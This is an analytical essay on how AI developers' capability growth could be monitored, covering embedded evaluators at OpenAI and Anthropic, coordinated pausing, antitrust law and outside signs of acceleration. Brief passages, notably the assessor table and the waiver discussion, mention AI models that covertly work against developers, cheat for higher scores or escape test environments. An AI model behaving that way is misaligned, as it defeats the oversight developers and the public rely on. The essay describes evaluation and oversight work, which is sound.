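OpenAI's program is narrower. Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task.

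| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and how well its monitoring works | For the first task, access to monitoring records and saved versions of the model from that one run |
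| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for a higher score | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays in publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo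 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to describe such conditions in public an essential part of the deal. The right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where something is missing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise, and he likens Goodfire's role to contract work. A more basic problem for policing growth is that none of the four assessors is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI's capabilities are rising. They are looking for misaligned models and weak safeguards. An assessor might notice a jump in capabilities, but only in the part of the company it was allowed to see.

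### How far the comparison with banks goes

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors have legal authority, so a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their questions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that many METR staff might fail that standard.

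Gyges wrote in mid-September, a month before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, because an evaluator who can publish freely has some power even without legal authority. Competitors would also notice if Anthropic expelled METR, and would probably assume the worst. The social ties are harder to fix because few people understand frontier training and most of them know each other. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory, so developers couldn't revoke it, and the arrangement would be much closer to the banking model.

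The comparison also fails because no agency yet has a bank regulator's role in overseeing AI capability growth. In the United States, a bank examiner's findings about a particular bank are confidential, but competing banks don't need to see them because the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. An AI developer that has agreed to slow down has no such regulator to rely on, so it wants to know whether the others are slowing down too.

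### Passing the news on

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a finding at one developer could lead all of them to stop. Their scheme has five stages:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, restricts access to any similar models it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
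3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

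| Version | Who checks compliance | Who informs the other developers | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Developers, by publishing test results and incidents | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
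| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett are skeptical of the pausing agreement, a contract under which developers would police each other. They doubt that developers would sign one. A developer that did sign could continue development instead of pausing and pay the penalty, and a direct agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. A third party would run the tests, but the developer whose model failed would have to tell its rivals itself.

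Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. Every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, lets it test all of its frontier models, and agrees to pause when the auditor says any participant's model has failed a test. Each contract also permits the auditor to notify the other developers, so no developer has to report its own failure to a rival. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and its access would let it check, at least to some extent, whether a developer had paused. If the developers hired different auditors, they would have trouble agreeing on a common threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might want its auditor to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

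Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which scrutiny of one AI developer by another was among the least popular proposals. Its average score was 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, which still indicates more agreement than disagreement. Respondents who worked at AI developers gave it 1.2, compared with 0.3 from academics and 0.2 from civil society, but these differences were not statistically significant.

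A mutual auditor would have enormous power, because its judgment would sometimes decide whether a developer had to pause, which could cost that developer billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett leave it to others to set the thresholds for stopping and resuming, although the companies would fight over exactly these. Their trigger for a pause is also a dangerous ability rather than fast growth. A model could improve very quickly at running AI experiments without failing a test about weapons, so an auditor policing growth would also need an agreed measure of progress.

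Competing developers have already shared something close to an auditor for a short time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during those months, for a study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Although METR had no power to make any company pause, all four competitors trusted it with this access at the same time.

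That trust requires good security, because an auditor with access to four developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR (2026) reported two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a digital key and used up a large amount of METR's credit for running public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

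### What a rival would need to receive

A rival wouldn't need to know how another company had trained its model. If Google and Anthropic had agreed to limit capability growth, Google would need to know whether Anthropic was within the limit, which measure and date that finding referred to, and how much of Anthropic the inspector had been able to see. A finding of compliance means little if the inspector saw only one training run out of five. The findings would also have to be comparable, because two inspectors using different methods could both report compliance while one company's capabilities grew twice as fast as the other's. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

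Regular reports would work better than alarms. If an inspector speaks up only when something is wrong, silence could mean that the company is complying or that it has stopped cooperating. If every participant receives a short report on each company every week, a missing report is itself a warning. The inspector should also be able to answer "I can't tell", much as Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

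Even a one-word report reveals information to competitors. If Google hears that Anthropic has exceeded the limit, it learns that a big improvement is possible and may look for the same one. The agreement would therefore have to settle beforehand what happens after such a report, so that racing isn't the natural reaction.

Inspectors would also have to tell the other developers quickly. Suppose an inspector notices on the third day of Anthropic's 14-day wait that researchers are already using the new model to design its successor. If the inspector can notify the other developers the next day, ten days of the wait remain. If the finding must wait for a report that takes six weeks to write and check for confidential information, they learn of it on day 45, a month after the wait ended. Under a legally required wait of 60 days, they would still have about two weeks to object. METR now works inside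 Anthropic and has agreed to assess parts of OpenAI, so it would be a natural choice to pass on such findings. But it sees much more of one company than of the other, and each company would have to allow it to tell rivals promptly.

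## The view that coordination among rivals is itself the danger

Some critics object to AI developers setting or enforcing one another's pace at all, even through a neutral inspector. Their concern is that the contracts and reports behind a safety agreement could look identical to those behind a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to hold back output or keep prices up. Suppose Anthropic and Google have agreed to slow down, and an inspector tells each of them every week whether the other is complying. Those reports protect the public if the limit exists to prevent a disaster, but they protect a cartel if it exists so that both companies can go on charging for models they have already built.

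Critics can hold this view without accusing anyone of lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's fears are genuine but concludes that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

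### Who gains from a slower race

A limit on capability growth that applies equally to every company tends to preserve their ranking. Say a challenger trails the leader by 10 points on some measure of capability, and over the next year the challenger would have gained 20 points and the leader 10. Without a limit, they would end the year level, but with a limit of 10 points a year, the challenger would still trail by 10. A company that was falling further behind might welcome the limit. But it hurts a challenger that is about to catch up and would have given customers a better choice.

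Mandatory inspections could favor leaders too. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to make the whole industry do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which answers part of the complaint, but a challenger would lose that exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders.

If AI developers agreed to slow down, customers could pay more than they otherwise would, even if prices never rose. Much of the pressure to cut a model's price comes from better models, so if none arrive, a developer can sell the old one at full price for longer. It also saves the cost of training a replacement. In the prisoner's dilemma that developers use to explain why they can't slow down alone, both companies do better if both hold back. Two companies that only wanted to spend less on research would face the same payoffs.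 Those payoffs don't include the effects on customers or the public, so the developers' agreement that they would all be better off is no evidence that anyone else would be.

The industry's structure makes this worry more serious. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated, and argue that leaving such an oligopoly unregulated does economic, social and political harm. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought after the fact.

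Some critics care less about prices than about who decides how fast AI develops. A slower pace might prevent a catastrophe and give workers time to adjust, but it might also delay a medicine. A private agreement gives patients and workers no say in that choice. OpenAI itself said in June 2026 that governments must set the rules, and Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. But no government had set a pace. Voters did not choose the current pace either, so blocking an agreement among developers would give them the decision only if a legislature then took it up.

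### Capture of the inspectors

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Karpf expects this to happen to embedded evaluators, largely because of pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its competitors have offered top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. He thinks an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the engineers, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

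Karpf thinks monitoring works only if the government enforces it, including with the threat of very large fines. Enforcement would secure the evaluators' access but do much less about their pay. Government inspectors also earn far less than $400,000, and they could leave for the same jobs.

### A cartel has to see its members' output

George Stigler explained in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) why cartels have trouble lasting. Each member does best if it secretly undercuts the others while they keep to the agreement. The agreement survives only if members can detect cheating, which they often have to infer, for instance from customers leaving for no obvious reason. Stigler noted that public agencies made detection much easier by opening sealed bids in public, because every bidder could see exactly what the others had offered.

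Members of an agreement about pace need to see one another's technical progress, which is hard to observe from outside. A developer that had secretly agreed to stop improving its models could train a better one for months before the other members noticed. A pact to hold back would therefore probably collapse, so the secrecy that frustrates safety inspectors gives customers some protection. An inspector who reported every member's pace to the others would remove that protection.

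Revealing less detail doesn't solve the problem. A cartel needs to know whether each member has cheated, and it can learn that from a yes or no, without seeing anyone's trade secrets.

In health care guidance that they withdrew in 2023, U.S. antitrust agencies said they would generally not challenge providers for exchanging price and wage information through a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of it. Peer policing, by contrast, needs current figures for a single named company. Google could not learn from an industry average whether Anthropic had broken its promise, and three-month-old data could come too late.

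### Section 1 and the safety defense

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how courts apply it to competitors. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause looks like a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

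If Google and Meta exchanged lists of jailbreaks, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case. But if they agreed not to start a training run before June, the court might find the agreement illegal without considering their reasons for it.

Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because teams can't play the sport without agreeing on some rules. The Court still struck down the broadcast limits. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since they already make and sell their models without such an agreement.

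Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is harmful, because Congress has decided in favor of competition.

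Developers who say that racing makes them cut corners on safety make much the same argument as the engineers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward them because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The point about outsiders seems weak, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The Court considered public safety in that case and still ruled that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. The size of the possible harm is a better reason for leniency, but a judge would have to accept it.

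Some antitrust specialists would not want a judge to weigh competition against safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed experts, one of whom argues that the 1978 decision may rule out such trade-offs. The same expert thinks the antitrust agencies are not competent to judge them, and fears that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses.

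### How the safeguards become evidence

The legal risk depends on how tightly an agreement binds its members. Felstead applies antitrust law to Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing and finds little risk in the voluntary version, where each developer decides for itself whether to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so Anthropic can decide alone to delay a training run for as long as it likes.

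A shared auditor, with whom each developer signs a separate contract, carries more risk. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Google and Anthropic could be liable even without a contract between them, because courts sometimes find a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared partner. A federal appeals court reached that kind of conclusion in 2015 about Apple, which had organized a group of publishers to raise e-book prices.

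A formal agreement to pause is the most vulnerable of these to an antitrust challenge, because the developers would promise one another to restrict supply. Felstead notes that the terms needed to make such a pause effective would also prove that an agreement existed.

| Term | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No company will stop unless it expects the others to | To show that the companies agreed |
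| Notice | The others must learn when a model has failed a test | To show that they coordinated their timing |
| Verification | A company could otherwise keep training in secret | To show that they monitored each other's output |
| Penalties | Breaking the promise would otherwise pay | To show that the promise was binding |

Plaintiffs challenging a pause agreement could use the written contract as evidence, whereas in an ordinary price-fixing case they may have to infer a secret deal from prices that move together. A lawyer could reduce the legal risk by removing the contract's provisions for penalties, notice and an inspector, but each deletion would make the pause easier to break. Developers might also avoid cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter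 even joint safety testing that is clearly beneficial. A company that won its case could still spend years in court, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers took the theory to court on September 18, 2026, within a week of Amodei's September essay, by filing *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* as a class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They say the agreement made their subscriptions less valuable, and they want a jury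 trial, an injunction and treble damages, or three times the loss they can prove.

The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Their complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and sincerity would not be a defense if a court applied the per se rule.

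Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane disclosed that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If this argument succeeds, a developer that openly asks whether cooperation is legal will create evidence against itself. Companies would then have reason to be less open about any slowdown, and openness is one of the few protections the public has.

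The case has clear weaknesses. An executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised anything, and the public statements set no common limit or date. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs also do not object to the defendants asking Congress, the White House or an agency to develop AI regulation. Much of what the executives said could count as such a request. Lehane's disclosure is potentially more damaging because it concerns work the companies were already doing together, but the plaintiffs would have to show that this work included slowing down.

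The loss would also be hard to measure, since nobody knows how much subscribers would have valued a model that was never built. If a jury decided that slower progress had cost ten million people $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling. An injunction might matter more to the companies, because it could forbid them to coordinate their pace at all.

The suit was eleven weeks old in early December, and no ruling had been reported. Antitrust class actions often take years, so developers may have to decide whether to cooperate long before a court rules on whether cooperation is legal.

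### Washington's response

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect joint safety work among AI developers. He would like new guidelines to explain when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason.

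*FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at an event on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. But the administration took a similar line in October, calling AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out of a profitable market. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a narrow waiver, so a request this broad would give the critics some support.

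Congress has been more receptive, at least to a limited exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill, before further negotiations. When the subscribers sued in September, they could still say that Congress had not enacted an exemption.

By mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating what the agencies should do. Most of those consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they believe properly structured safety talks can go ahead.

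### What rivals could lawfully monitor

Defenders of coordination have three main replies, and each would let rivals see something different.

| Arrangement | What rivals could monitor | What would remain risky or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A law that sets the pace | Whatever the law makes public, such as audit results or a notice that a company has broken the limit | Private side deals, and records that only the regulator sees |
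| A narrow waiver | The subjects it names, such as cyberattacks or dangerous abilities | Training schedules and release plans, unless it names them too |
| Talks with officials present | Test methods, security incidents and results for released models | Any promise to slow down |

A binding law is the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, Felstead writes, the problem would largely disappear. Rivals would not need to set the limit or penalize violators, though they could still report their suspicions to the regulator. In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The reports would give competitors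 more information, but reporting alone would not limit anyone's pace. Amodei's proposed speed limit would do that, and it would have to pass a Congress whose two houses, Parekh notes, come under Democratic control in January.

Leading developers will lobby over the thresholds in any law, so capture would remain a worry. But challengers and customers can lobby too, and a later Congress can change the law, while none of them would be in a private meeting between Google and Anthropic.

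A waiver is more modest. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could create safe harbors for safety work or copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The 2015 law behind that exemption lets companies exchange information about threats but does not permit them to exchange prices or plans for future competition. A developer's next training run is surely such a plan. A similar waiver could therefore let OpenAI warn Google that a type of model had learned to escape its test environment, but not let the two compare training schedules. To allow peer policing, a waiver would have to cover those plans too. A U.S. waiver also would not bind the European Union, which enforces its own ban on cartels.

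Developers could begin talks without Congress. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they can legally do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One existing option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Several of the Chamber's experts favored this option. A letter could cover a shared set of capability tests, for example, or specify how old and how detailed any exchanged results may be. It would not prevent consumers from suing, as they did in *Buist*.

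An official's presence also does not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their program to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the companies had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. Officials at a meeting of AI developers could keep a discussion of test methods from drifting into release dates, but they could not authorize a pause merely by attending.

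Antitrust law interferes much less with a developer that watches its rivals on its own. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so OpenAI's staff can test Anthropic's public models, read its job advertisements and estimate how much compute it has bought. They can also publish what they find or take it to a regulator. But they can't agree with Anthropic on what either company will do about it, and they have only the evidence visible from outside the company.

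## Can a rival see a capability jump in time?

Antitrust law allows OpenAI to study Anthropic from the outside. The outward signs of a capability jump vary in how soon they appear and how many ordinary explanations they have.

| What a rival can observe | When it appears | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Often weeks or months after the company starts using them | The company may keep its best model to itself |
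| Benchmark scores | Soon after release, though a change in trend takes several more models to confirm | Developers train for some tests and neglect others |
| Published research and code figures | When the company chooses | Companies hold back their most useful methods |
| Chip and power purchases | Months or years before the models they are for | The same chips serve customers, and a better algorithm needs no extra chips |
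| Hiring | Months before any result | New staff may be working on a product |
| Revenue and prices | After customers have the model | Sales depend on much besides capability |

Benchmark scores are the most direct of these signs, but they are slow to reveal a jump. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and it dated the acceleration to April 2024. The data ran to November 2025, 19 months later. Someone may well have noticed the change sooner, but nobody can tell a new trend from one unusually good model until more models arrive.

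A rival can also miss an acceleration by relying on the wrong test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures, and one of them showed none. That measure came from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of task.

Revenue can mislead in the other direction, because total revenue can grow faster even when no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early data for 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total's growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of it, even if neither company's growth sped up.

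Companies also publish figures about their own work, but these are hard to convert into research speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and METR (2026) warned in another note that code output is hard to translate into research productivity.

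### Models that are still inside the company

All of these signs are weakest when a company uses a powerful model without selling it. Claude Mythos is the best-known case from 2026. Rivals learned of it in late March, when Fortune reported on leaked drafts from Anthropic. Anthropic announced the model in April, but rivals still did not learn how it was built. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the preview version, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains came from human research and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. Anthropic called that evidence the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

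Competitors needed those details to know how worried to be. If the jump came from a good idea by Anthropic's researchers, others could have the same idea and catch up. If Claude had done much of the research, the next jump might come sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Mythos's benchmark scores would have been the same in either case. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

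For its preliminary check of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, the outside tester METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. A competitor would normally have to wait for the release and then test the model as a customer.

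### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside measurement so far of how fast a frontier developer is improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

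The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR placed each model on a timeline and compared how steeply scores rose before and after October 2025. To include models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline, METR dated each one by the day when most employees could start using it.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
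|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the assumed distribution of question difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. The staff who worked on the assessment did not all agree. All of the figures are for tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, so progress on messier work could be slower.

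METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so a rival counting Anthropic's chips would have had no reason to suspect an acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but considered this very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but personal productivity can differ greatly from the pace of a whole company.

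Most of the evidence that METR found informative is missing from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since an engineer at Google who learned which changes had made training more efficient could try them too. But the companies with the most interest in checking METR's finding are then the ones Anthropic most wanted to keep the evidence from. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

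The public learned of the speedup late as well. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before an outsider could say so publicly, and that outsider had been working inside the company for most of that time.

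### Could OpenAI have found this alone?

A rival can probably see part of a jump in time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the ordinary Epoch index also shows Anthropic's progress roughly doubling in speed in late 2025. That index uses public models, so OpenAI's staff could have drawn the same graph.

Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation, though. The same index shows OpenAI's models improving faster by a similar factor in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration couldn't come from the same technique, adopted a year later. In that case, the faster pace would be a one-time change that a competitor had already been through. If Claude is instead doing a growing share of the research, the pace should keep increasing.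 A rival deciding whether to object would want to know which explanation is right, but it can't yet tell from public scores.

Analysts disagree even about the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that from public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and came to think that there was both a substantial jump at Mythos and a moderate acceleration afterwards. By dprkay's reading, two of the unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The best hidden model may therefore sometimes be only a little better than the best public one, but a competitor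 has no way of knowing when that is true.

OpenAI has one advantage over other outsiders, because it knows how much AI is speeding up its own research and can guess that Anthropic's experience is similar. That guess would give OpenAI reasonable grounds for suspicion but would hardly persuade anyone else.

METR's conclusions were useful even to readers who could not see the evidence behind them. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public report with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. A competitor could have made the same comparison on the day METR published.

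### What OpenAI's own numbers gave away

Later in November, outsiders found an acceleration at OpenAI without going inside at all. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does on text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p

N is the number of pieces of text, and p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

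On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use loss to compare themselves with one another. He acknowledged that this would let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between) went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

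The calculation is simple enough for any competitor to do, but competitors lacked the data until OpenAI released it, about nine months after the faster decline began. METR also left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

As with Anthropic, people disagree about the cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information mostly explains the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the graph is steep partly because accumulated research took effect all at once, and it should flatten.

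Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A company that made all its gains at that stage could publish its losses every week and appear to make no progress. The published figures also come from text in OpenAI's own codebase, so Google can't compare its models with them unless the companies agree on a common test set. Still, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers loss a much better measure to track than compute, because a large part of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

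### How long a jump could hide in the error bars

As a made-up example, suppose time horizons normally double every 3.6 months, every developer starts at 27 hours, and one developer secretly halves its doubling time to 1.8 months. After t months, its horizon is 2^(t/3.6) times what the normal trend would give.

| Months since the speedup (illustrative) | Horizon on trend | Horizon of the secret racer | Ratio |
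|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1.0 |
| 3 | 48 hours | 86 hours | 1.8 |
| 6 | 86 hours | 272 hours | 3.2 |
| 9 | 153 hours | 864 hours | 5.7 |

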